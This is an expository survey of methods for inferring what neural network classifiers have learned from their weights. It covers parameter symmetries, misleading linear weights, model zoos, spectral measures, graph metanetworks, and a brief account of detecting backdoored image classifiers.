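# Reading what a neural network classifier has learned from its parameters

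## Parameters, functions and what it means to read one from the other

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog". A neural network classifier is defined by its architecture and its parameters. The architecture specifies which arithmetic operations happen in what order, and the parameters (usually called "weights") are the numbers used in those operations. Engineers choose the architecture. A training algorithm then sets the parameters by starting from random values and repeatedly making small adjustments, so that the network's outputs on a collection of labelled examples move closer to the labels. The parameters are fixed once training stops, and anyone who has them and knows the architecture can compute the classifier's answer to any input.

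So in one sense nothing is hidden. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, starts from this observation and asks why researchers don't simply learn a function from weights to interpretations. But the numbers come without labels. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, has 1.2 million of them, and the file contains no description of what the network responds to, what data it came from, or whether it does something odd on rare inputs. Researchers have built many methods for inferring such facts from the numbers, and all of them face two difficulties. Many different sets of weights give the same function, and even a weight with an obvious role can suggest a false conclusion. Both problems appear even in examples small enough to check by hand.

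### The XOR network

Exclusive or (XOR) is the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two inputs that should give 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the two that should give 0, as Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, explains. A classifier that only adds up weighted inputs therefore cannot compute XOR. A network with two hidden neurons can:

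f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU term is one hidden neuron. The "sum neuron" has incoming weights 1 and 1 and a bias (an added constant) of 0. The "overlap neuron" has the same incoming weights and a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless the inputs add up to more than 1. The outgoing weights are 1 and −2. With an output bias of 0 that makes nine parameters, since biases count as weights too. All four inputs come out right:

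| x₁ | x₂ | Sum neuron | Overlap neuron | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The values in the two neuron columns are activations. They change with the input, while the weights do not.

We can turn f into a classifier by giving class 1 the score f and class 0 a constant score of ½, then picking the class with the higher score. Raw scores like these are called logits. Most classifiers convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. On the input (0, 1), the logits are ½ for class 0 and 1 for class 1, so class 1 gets a probability of about 62%. Adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so even the logits contain information that doesn't affect the classifier's answer.

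The network also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1. Its output depends only on the total x₁ + x₂. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the total goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate, reaching 0 at a total of 2 and continuing to fall. At the centre of the square, (½, ½), which has no entry in the XOR table, the network outputs 1.

### Different numbers, same function

Now swap the two neurons, each with all its weights, so that the overlap neuron comes first. Then triple the overlap neuron's incoming weights and bias, and divide its outgoing weight by three:

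f(x₁, x₂) = −⅔·ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

On (1, 1) this gives −⅔·3 + 2 = 0, as before, and it agrees with the original on every other input. The swap doesn't affect the output because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. The rescaling doesn't affect it because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z). The same holds for any positive factor but not for negative ones, since ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

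A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that doesn't change the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these symmetries for the common building blocks of networks, nearly all of which allow neurons to be reordered. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, which is 2 for the XOR network, 3,628,800 for a layer of ten and more than 10¹⁵⁷ for a layer of a hundred. With several hidden layers, these counts multiply. Each hidden ReLU neuron can also be rescaled by any positive factor, so each ordering has infinitely many versions. The XOR network has nine parameters, but rescaling its two hidden neurons accounts for two dimensions, so the function can vary in at most seven.

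The XOR network has no other symmetries that matter. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, proved that if two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and both meet three conditions, swaps and positive rescalings turn one into the other. The conditions are that a network has no redundant neurons, that no two of its neurons switch on along the same line, and that no group of its neurons has terms that add up to a constant when the ReLUs are removed. The XOR network meets these conditions, since its neurons switch on along x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, and its terms without the ReLUs, x₁ + x₂ and −2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), are not constant, alone or added together.

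The last condition looks like a technicality, but a network that breaks it can be quite ordinary-looking. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks compute the same function. Where a neuron in one computes ReLU(z), its counterpart in the other computes ReLU(−z). Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, each change of sign leaves a linear term. Here the three linear terms sum to −4, which the output bias absorbs. At the input (0, 0) both networks output −6, but all three neurons of the upper network are off and all three of the lower one are on. Explaining the function by listing which inputs each neuron responds to would therefore give opposite accounts for the two networks. Such cases are exceptions, though. Ramakrishnan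 also proved that arbitrarily close to any setting of the weights there is another for which swapping and rescaling neurons are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function.

The most general result for deeper networks comes from Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. They proved that in fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, no sufficiently regular ("quasianalytic") map of the whole parameter space preserves the function, other than swaps and rescalings. Other changes can still preserve the function for particular weights, and in deeper networks this doesn't require the weights to take exact values. Suppose that two neurons beyond the first hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and no negative bias. Their inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so the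 two neurons never switch off, and their outputs can be mixed together and then separated again in the next layer. This remains possible after small changes to the weights. When Petzka and colleagues looked at a simple trained digit classifier, about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative, so this particular case is probably rare in practice. But *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes other cases that span three or more layers. Swaps and rescalings are therefore the minimum set of changes that preserve a deep network's function, and some networks allow more.

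A single weight therefore means little by itself. The overlap neuron's outgoing weight was −2, is now −⅔, and could be any negative number. Petzka and colleagues make the general point that if a property is supposed to belong to the function, a formula for it in terms of weights must give the same value under every symmetry, or the property is ill-defined. Anyone who trains a metanetwork, a model that takes another network's weights as input, also has to account for these symmetries.

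The symmetries are the easier of the two difficulties, since one can often undo them, for instance by sorting neurons and fixing their scales. Recovering parameters from the function is also fairly well studied. Deng and colleagues review algorithms that reconstruct a ReLU network's weights, up to the order and scale of its neurons, only by querying it and locating the inputs where neurons switch on. These algorithms produce a list of numbers that still has to be interpreted.

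### Linear weights mislead as well

A linear classifier has no hidden neurons to reorder. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but a large weight is not a reliable sign that the input is informative. Neuroscientists routinely treated it as one in classifiers trained on brain recordings, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why they should not.

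Suppose a classifier receives two measurement channels. Channel x₁ picks up the signal that distinguishes the classes plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat (x₁ = signal + noise). Channel x₂ picks up only the disturbance (x₂ = noise). The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal, so its weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although x₂ alone carries no information about the class.

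An uninformative channel can even get a larger weight than an informative one. In another example, the two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and identical means on x₂, while the channels' fluctuations are negatively correlated. Channel x₁ alone correlates with the class label at 0.83, and x₂ alone at only 0.04. The optimal classifier reaches 0.92 by giving x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The sign of a weight is no more reliable than its size. In the paper's illustration, a surgeon who decided where to cut by looking at classifier weights could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

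Haufe and colleagues distinguish two objects that people had confused. A filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal from the channels, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a classifier with one output, each entry of the pattern is proportional to the covariance between that channel and the output. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure signal. Its covariance with x₁ is the signal's variance, and its covariance with x₂ is zero if signal and noise are unrelated. The filter is therefore (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), which is the answer the neuroscientist wanted. Filter and pattern are the same, up to scale, only when the channels are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of brain recordings.

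The weights (1, −1) describe the classifier correctly, since adding 1 to x₂ lowers the output by 1. The mistake is to read them as a description of the data. Correcting this requires the covariance of the channels, which the weights don't contain. Haufe and colleagues add that nonlinear models have the same problem, but without a correction as simple as this one.

### Three kinds of fact and three kinds of access

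The question "What has this network learned?" can mean several things, and much confusion about reading weights comes from treating evidence about one meaning as evidence about another.

Some questions are about how the network was trained, including on what data, with what settings and for how long. Others are about its behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Accuracy on a test set is a fact about behaviour. A third kind is about its mechanism, the steps it takes to get from input to output. The XOR network's mechanism is to count the ones in its input and subtract 2 if there are two. There are no facts about its training, because a person can write its weights down directly.

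Two networks can give the same answers on a set of test inputs but compute them differently. The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) also computes XOR on the four corners, but it does so by taking the absolute difference between the inputs, without counting. Testing only the corners cannot distinguish it from the XOR network, but at (½, ½) it outputs 0 and the XOR network outputs 1. Examples from large classifiers are less tidy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The models classified such photographs correctly, but this mechanism would fail on a fish in the sea, where there are no fingers to detect.

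Some properties of the weights can carry information about training even though they have no effect on the network's behaviour. For example, weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, tends to balance the size of each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so balanced neurons are a hint that the network was trained with it. Tripling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three removes this hint without changing any of the network's outputs.

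Mechanism is the most ambitious of the three targets. Sharkey and colleagues say that we understand a network's decisions when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, a plausible explanation of the weights is weak evidence of understanding until someone has tested a prediction from it. Much of the research on mechanisms involves looking for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

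Methods also differ in what information they use. Some use only the weights, some run the network on chosen inputs and look at the outputs, and some record the activations as the network runs. Anyone who has the weights can do all three, but a customer who reaches a classifier over the internet may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs.

Weights alone can support a claim about every possible input. Both neurons of the XOR network weight x₁ and x₂ equally, so its output can depend only on x₁ + x₂. Testing could not establish this, because running a network gives certainty only about the inputs one tries. Activations contain much more information than outputs, and Atkinson says it would be foolish to discard them, but they too depend on which inputs someone chose. If a network does something unusual only when several rare conditions coincide, an ordinary dataset may never trigger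 it. This is his argument for reading weights as a complement to the other methods, and it seems to be the best one. The filter example shows the argument's limit, because a question about both the data and the network can't be answered without some data.

### Some recurring tools

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. The XOR network's incoming weights form a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which is a single piece with strength 2 whose input and output directions are both (1, 1)/√2. The other singular value is 0. Its input direction, (1, −1)/√2, is the difference between the inputs, which has no effect on the network, as the algebra already showed. SVD also has the symmetry problem. The rescaling changes the matrix's rows to (3, 3) and (1, 1), which raises the strength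 from 2 to about 4.5 even though the function and the input direction stay the same.

Superposition makes activations harder to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers hoped to interpret networks neuron by neuron, then found that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. This is probably because networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane, though no neuron then corresponds to any one feature. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along the other two gives −½, which a ReLU sets to 0. If two are present at strength 1, each reads as ½, so the scheme works only as long as the features seldom occur together.

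Papers in this literature often use two scores. One is R², which measures how well a method predicts a number. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and predictions with larger squared errors than that score below 0. If three networks have accuracies of 70, 80 and 90% and a method predicts 72, 80 and 88%, R² is 0.96. If the true accuracies were 78, 80 and 82% and the errors were the same size, R² would be 0. A high R² may therefore depend as much on how widely the networks' accuracies vary as on how precise the method is.

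A detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two tampered networks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the detector orders three of the four tampered-clean pairs correctly, and its AUC is 0.75.

### Early attempts

People were reading weights as soon as they could train hidden neurons. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made the standard training method famous, printed the weights of a network that had learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetric about its middle. In each of the network's two hidden neurons, mirror-image inputs have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetric row cancels to zero, both neurons stay off, and the output comes on. The weights on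 each side have sizes of roughly 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of about 1:2:4. As with binary digits, each of the eight possible half-rows therefore gives a different sum, which only its own mirror image can cancel. Any other row turns on one of the two neurons, which suppresses the output. The weights thus completely explain how the network classifies all 64 possible inputs.

The same paper also describes a harder case, a network that learned the relationships in two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Rumelhart and colleagues drew the weights from the 24 people to six hidden neurons as black and white rectangles. One neuron separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. The reading is persuasive, but the conditions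 were favorable. Each input stood for one named person, so it was clear which person each weight concerned. The researchers had also used weight decay specifically to make the weights easier to interpret, so that a weight's final size would reflect its usefulness.

Larger networks were hard to inspect by eye, so in the 1990s researchers looked for more systematic tools. DeMetz and Brooks (1993) applied SVD to the input weights of a network trained on simulated target signals. Others attempted the more ambitious task of rule extraction, which meant replacing a trained network with explicit if-then rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, began with rules from human experts, built them into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted the revised rules. They reported that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the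 network, that people could understand them, and that they performed better than rules from methods that revise symbolic rules directly.

Their networks were easier to interpret because the neurons started with meanings supplied by an expert, whereas an ordinary network starts from random numbers. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that two classifiers behave the same way, since they can be right equally often but wrong on different inputs. Other researchers of the period didn't examine the weights. They queried the trained network and built a decision tree from its outputs. The tree is a readable approximation of the network's behaviour, but its steps may be unrelated to the network's own.

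## Training a second model to predict properties from weights

Rumelhart and colleagues could explain their networks because the networks were tiny and each input had a known meaning. Another approach doesn't require researchers to understand how the networks work. They train thousands of networks, record a property of each, such as its accuracy, and train a second model (a metanetwork) to predict that property from the weights. This is close to Atkinson's idea of learning interpretations directly from weights, except that the predictions are mostly single numbers or labels.

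Researchers first build a model zoo, a collection of trained networks labelled with the properties they want to predict. They then choose how to present each network's weights to the predictor, train the predictor on part of the zoo, and test it on the rest. The test score is usually high, but its meaning depends heavily on which networks the zoo contains.

### Summary statistics

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). All had the same 4,970-weight architecture, with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by one ordinary layer. They differed in training settings (hyperparameters), including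 the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the learning rate (the size of the adjustments), the starting weights and the amount of training data. Many learned almost nothing. On three of the datasets the most common accuracy was around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached only 56%.

Unterthiner and colleagues computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of each layer's weights and, separately, of its biases, which gave 56 numbers per network. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on half of the networks for each dataset, or 15,000, and it predicted the accuracy of the other half with an R² between 0.984 and 0.993. Using all 4,970 weights instead gave a slightly lower R², between 0.970 and 0.989, probably because quartiles are hard to learn from raw weights and 56 features need fewer training examples than thousands.

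These statistics don't change when neurons swap places, so the predictor needn't learn that symmetry. But they also don't change under some edits that ruin a network. In the XOR network, suppose only the two outgoing weights are exchanged, so that the sum neuron gets −2 and the overlap neuron gets 1. Each layer's statistics stay the same, but the outputs on the four corners become 0, −2, −2 and −3. None exceeds ½, so the classifier always outputs class 0 and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The 56 numbers therefore can't determine the accuracy of arbitrary weights. They predict the accuracy of trained networks only because training produces a small, unusual subset of all possible weights, and Unterthiner and colleagues deliberately limited their question to that subset.

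Among the CIFAR-10 networks in this zoo trained with the Adam or RMSProp optimizer, the near-chance performers were exactly those whose largest final-layer bias was below 0.1. Biases started at zero, so such small values probably mean that training made little progress. Because the zoo contains so many failed networks, a predictor can achieve much of its R² just by detecting them.

The predictor also worked to some extent on networks trained on datasets that its own training had not covered. Its absolute predictions shifted, so Unterthiner and colleagues instead measured how well it ranked the networks. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Across datasets, τ ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, so the predictor put 80 to 90% of pairs in the right order.

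Accuracy was harder to predict for larger networks. For 216 ResNets, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers, the predictor used only the statistics of the final layer, which have the same form in any architecture. For the three widths of ResNet, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. The predictions agreed better with accuracy on the training images (0.30, 0.62 and 0.50) than with accuracy on new ones. The two accuracies were almost identical in the zoo of small networks, so the predictor could not have learned to distinguish them from that zoo.

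### Predicting the training settings

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) predicted training settings from a classifier's weights. They trained 16,000 image classifiers on five datasets and saved each one at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. The networks had between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights. The metanetworks that made the predictions were convolutional networks that took the weights as one long list. Before training them, the researchers removed every classifier that had failed to learn, so detecting failure could not help the metanetworks predict the settings.

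Given all the weights of a network with a fixed architecture, the metanetworks could predict fairly accurately which dataset, optimizer, activation function and initialisation method were used, and whether the training images had been altered. Only the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) was hard to predict. A linear classifier using statistics from each layer did nearly as well for several settings. Its most useful statistic for predicting the dataset was how sharply neighbouring weights differ in the first layer's filters. This makes sense because those differences determine how strongly a filter responds to edges in the images. The biases of the convolutional layers were the most useful for predicting the optimizer.

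Eilertsen and colleagues then varied the architecture too, and gave the metanetworks only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in each network, about 5% of the total on average. Initialisation was the easiest setting to recognise, followed by the activation function and the optimizer. The dataset was harder to recognise but still clearly detectable, especially from the convolutional layers. The metanetworks could even partly predict the size of the convolutional filters from weights in the later, fully connected layers.

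The success with initialisation is not very surprising, because training doesn't erase large differences in starting weights. One of the four methods set every starting weight to 0.1, another drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other two used much smaller random values. The traces of initialisation faded fastest in the earliest and last layers, which moved away from their starting values sooner than the middle layers.

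This complicates predicting accuracy. If the weights reveal the training settings and the settings largely determine accuracy, a predictor can do well without any information about what the network computes. Unterthiner and colleagues gave one predictor only the settings, and it reached an R² of 0.92 to 0.94. A predictor given weight statistics had 76 to 91% less squared error, and adding the settings hardly improved it. So the weights contain information about how training turned out as well as how it was set up. That information could still be something like whether a bias ever moved from its initial value, rather than what the network computes.

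### Spectral measures that need no zoo

Training thousands of copies of a large model is too expensive for almost anyone. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a measure that requires no other networks and no data. It starts from the singular values of a layer's weight matrix W. Their squares, divided by the number of rows N, are the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, and a histogram of them shows how the layer's strength is spread over different directions. The histogram ends abruptly for a matrix of ordinary random numbers, but in trained networks it usually has a long tail, meaning that a few directions are far stronger than the rest. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports such tails in nearly every pretrained architecture Martin and Mahoney had studied, across about 7,500 matrices.

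They fit the tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α). Doubling the eigenvalue makes it four times rarer if α is 2 and sixteen times rarer if α is 4, so a small α means a heavy tail. Their theory, "heavy-tailed self-regularization", predicts that layers with smaller α have stronger correlations among their weights and belong to better models. A free program called WeightWatcher does the fitting. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), an α between 2 and 4 is usually interpreted as a sign that the layer is well regularised, an α below 2 as a sign of overfitting, and an α above 4 as a sign that the layer is under-trained and close to random.

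To compare whole networks, Martin and Mahoney multiply each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and average the results over the layers. They call this "weighted alpha". Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested it on published image classifiers, using the test errors that others had reported. For comparison, they included two older measures, based on the sum of a layer's eigenvalues (the Frobenius norm) and on the largest one (the spectral norm). The table gives the R² of each measure within four series of models:

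| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Weighted alpha did best on the two ResNet series, but the plain spectral norm did better on the other two. The samples are also very small. Models in such a series differ mostly in depth, and the deeper ones tend to be more accurate, so anything that changes steadily with depth would get a high R². Martin and colleagues separately claim that the plain average of α can distinguish well-trained from poorly trained models where norms often cannot. That would be more useful to someone who has downloaded a model and has no test data.

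Reordering neurons doesn't affect the eigenvalues, and multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't affect α. But rescaling individual ReLU neurons by different factors can change α without changing the function. By the standard of Petzka and colleagues, α is therefore not a property of the function, but at best a property of the weights that usually accompanies good functions in networks trained in the usual ways.

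*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) also objects that the correlations across published models never established a quantitative predictive relationship under controlled conditions. Its experiments indicate that the predictive power of spectral measures depends mainly on whether the networks differ in data quality or in hyperparameters. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which uses the method, reports two kinds of exception: networks with α near or below 2 that generalise poorly, and very well-trained models that have layers with α far above 2. It also gives 2 to 6 as the range for good models, so a layer with an α of 5 would be acceptable by that rule but under-trained by WeightWatcher's usual one.

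A later theory, *SETOL* (2025), gives a reason for treating an exponent of 2 as critical. Below 2, the power law's variance is infinite and can't be estimated from data, which suggests that the layer would have difficulty learning anything more. (The variance is already infinite below 3, and at 2 the mean becomes infinite too.) But SETOL assumes its central idea, that the part of a layer responsible for generalisation sits in the tail, so it doesn't explain why a heavier tail should mean a better model.

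The origin of the tails is also uncertain. Correlations between weights can produce them, but so can a few very large weights, and *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) showed that training noise can generate such weights. To the extent that large weights cause the tails, α doesn't measure correlation. One could check this by shuffling the entries of a matrix, which destroys the correlations but keeps every value.

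### Metanetworks that respect symmetries

Layer statistics and the eigenvalues of separate layers don't record how neurons connect across the whole network. The full list of weights does, but a metanetwork given that list has to learn from examples that the order of neurons doesn't matter. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers moved from such summaries and raw weight lists towards metanetworks with such symmetries built in.

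Navon and colleagues (2023) and Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this with equivariant layers. A layer is equivariant if reordering the neurons of the input network reorders the layer's output in the same way and changes nothing else. A simple equivariant layer replaces each weight with a learned mixture of the weight itself and the means of its row, its column and the whole matrix. Means don't depend on order, so exchanging two rows of the input only exchanges the same two rows of the output. A metanetwork also has to combine neighbouring matrices, because a hidden neuron is a row of one matrix and a column of the next. Averaging over neurons at the end gives a prediction that doesn't depend on their order. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* that such a metanetwork works only for input networks of one width and depth.

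Lim and colleagues (2024) and Kofinas and colleagues (2024) introduced graph metanetworks, which treat the classifier as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are weights. Each node starts with a value computed from its bias, and each edge with one computed from its weight. In a message-passing step, every node adds up the messages it receives along its edges and uses the sum to update its value. Small neural networks compute the messages and updates. The same small networks are used at every node, so the metanetwork can process a graph of any size.

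One step on the XOR network shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each node holds one number, messages travel only forwards, a message is the weight times the sender's number, and a node adds its incoming messages to its own number. Hidden and output nodes start at their biases, and input nodes start at 1.

| Node | Start | Incoming messages | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
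| Input x₁ | 1 | none | 1 |
| Input x₂ | 1 | none | 1 |
| Sum neuron | 0 | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 | 2 |
| Overlap neuron | −1 | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 1·0 + (−2)·(−1) = 2 | 2 |

Swapping the two hidden neurons only swaps two rows of the table, so it doesn't change the total of 7 or a prediction that depends only on that total. Exchanging only the outgoing weights, the edit that ruined the classifier earlier, changes the output node's incoming sum to (−2)·0 + 1·(−1) = −1 and lowers the total to 4. Message passing can thus detect a change that the layer statistics miss. But it isn't automatically insensitive to rescaling. Rescaling the overlap neuron by a factor of three, as before, raises that neuron's value to 3 and the total to 9. A later variant, ScaleGMN, handles rescaling symmetry too.

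The values 2 and 1 in the hidden rows are also what the two neurons compute before the ReLU when the XOR network receives the input (1, 1). If the output node started again from its bias and collected messages from these updated values after a ReLU, it would get 1·2 − 2·1 = 0, the correct XOR output. A graph metanetwork with suitable rules can therefore run the network it takes as input. Training may not produce such rules, because it rewards any rules that predict the label.

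In real designs, nodes hold lists of numbers, messages often travel in both directions, and labels mark which input or output each end node represents, because swapping the "cat" and "dog" outputs would change the network's predictions. Researchers have also adapted equivariant metanetworks to LoRA adapters.

SANE, from Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024), gives up built-in symmetry to handle larger networks. It cuts the weight matrices into pieces, called tokens, and trains an autoencoder on them without labels. The autoencoder compresses its input into a short code from which it can reconstruct the original. A separate, small model then learns to predict a property, such as accuracy, from the codes.

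### How far this scales

Graph metanetworks need a lot of computation and memory because every step involves a calculation for every weight. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) report that a 21.7-million-parameter vision transformer (an image classifier that cuts pictures into patches and relates them to one another) becomes a graph with 19.8 million edges. Training a metanetwork with one message-passing layer on such graphs uses most of the memory of a 64-gigabyte graphics processor, and a second layer doesn't fit in what remains.

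Their solution applies one message-passing layer to the individual neurons, then merges each layer's neurons into a single node by taking the mean, maximum and standard deviation of their values. For the vision transformer, this leaves 88 nodes and 123 edges, so further steps take almost no computation. A three-level version adds an intermediate level, such as the transformer's attention heads (parallel units within a layer).

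Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also built new zoos. One contains 1,600 ResNet-18 classifiers of about 11 million parameters each, and another contains 728 vision transformers of 21.7 million parameters each. A third has 1,015 vision transformers of many shapes, from 2 to 86 million parameters. Their experiments used five snapshots of each network from different points in its training. The table gives the R² for predicting accuracy. The first three score columns are for networks broadly like those in the predictor's training set, although the exact architectures in the third are new. The last two test transfer to transformers larger than any in the training set and to transformers that started from a pretrained model not used in that set.

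| Method | ResNet-18 | Transformers, 21.7M | New shapes, up to 48M | Larger, 60–86M | Unfamiliar starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.890 | 0.811 | 0.554 | −1.112 | −0.048 |
| SANE | 0.604 | – | – | – | – |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.953 | 0.673 | 0.491 | −2.444 | −0.384 |
| Hierarchical, three levels | 0.945 | 0.979 | 0.941 | 0.046 | −0.109 |

On ResNet-18, the hierarchical metanetwork does no better than a flat graph metanetwork when there are plenty of training examples, but with a tenth of them it scores 0.906 and the flat version 0.840. The large gains are on transformers, where memory limits the flat version. Those gains arise partly because information can travel between distant layers in few steps. On a collection of tiny transformers, where deeper flat metanetworks fit in memory, one with eight layers ranked networks about as well as the hierarchical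 version but took 8.1 hours to train instead of 3.5. SANE scored low partly because its training set was about a fifth the size of the one its developers used.

The main results only cover networks with up to 48 million parameters, although the headline figure is 86 million. For transformers above 60 million, the hierarchical metanetwork did barely better than predicting the average accuracy for every network, and the simple layer statistics ranked these transformers more accurately (τ of 0.45 against 0.21). The test was hard because these transformers were both larger and much more accurate than those used in training, averaging 83% accuracy against 55%.

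The same metanetworks predicted robustness, measured as the error rate on images with noise, blur and other corruptions relative to a reference model's. On the 21.7-million-parameter transformers, the three-level version reached an R² of 0.985, against 0.959 for layer statistics. On ResNet-18, all the main methods scored about 0.93 to 0.94. Networks that do badly on clean images generally do badly on corrupted ones too, and the measure doesn't correct for this, so some of the success may just come from predicting accuracy on clean images.

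For backdoor detection, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 poisoned ResNet-18s for each of three attacks. They added a trigger to between 5% and 50% of the training images and relabelled those images as a chosen class. The trigger was a white patch in a corner, a faint version of the same patch, or a slight warping of the whole picture. The best hierarchical version had an AUC of at least 0.999 on all three attacks. Layer statistics reached 0.986 to 0.999. The flat graph metanetwork reached 0.977 on the white patch but was near 0.5 on the other two.

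This experiment controls for training settings unusually well, because every poisoned network had a clean twin with the same settings and random seed. The detectors are therefore unlikely to have identified poisoned networks by their settings. But they were tested on the same kinds of attack they were trained on, and at least 5% of each poisoned network's training images were poisoned. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a published detector to design a backdoor that evades it.

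### Function or training recipe?

A predictor can score well without using information about what a network computes, and the design of the zoo largely determines how easy this is. Unterthiner and colleagues used one random seed for each combination of settings, because networks that differ only in their seed can be almost interchangeable. In an earlier collection by other researchers, the gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less between seeds than across the whole collection. If such near-duplicates appear on both sides of the train-test split, the predictor can succeed by recognising them. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues guard against a similar leak by keeping all snapshots of one training run on the same side.

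They also criticise earlier zoos of ResNets and vision transformers for varying only the seed, since the networks then differ too little for the prediction to mean much. They varied the learning rate and weight decay instead. This makes the networks more diverse, but the predictor could again infer accuracy from the settings. A seed-only zoo avoids that problem, because settings that never vary can't explain why one network is better than another. Saving the same network at several points during training adds another shortcut, as the predictor may partly be estimating how long training had lasted.

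Transfer tests give better evidence. All 728 of the 21.7-million-parameter transformers started from one of five pretrained models, and an ordinary split puts descendants of all five in both the training and test sets. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues left the descendants of one model out of training, every method had a negative R² on them, as the table shows. These networks sorted the same photographs into the same 100 classes as the others, so a predictor that could work out a network's function from its weights should have done much better. This problem was not visible in the ordinary test scores. Layer statistics had an overall τ of 0.855 on networks from the four familiar starting models, but within one of those four groups τ was −0.09, slightly worse than random ordering. Much of the overall score must therefore have come from differences between the groups.

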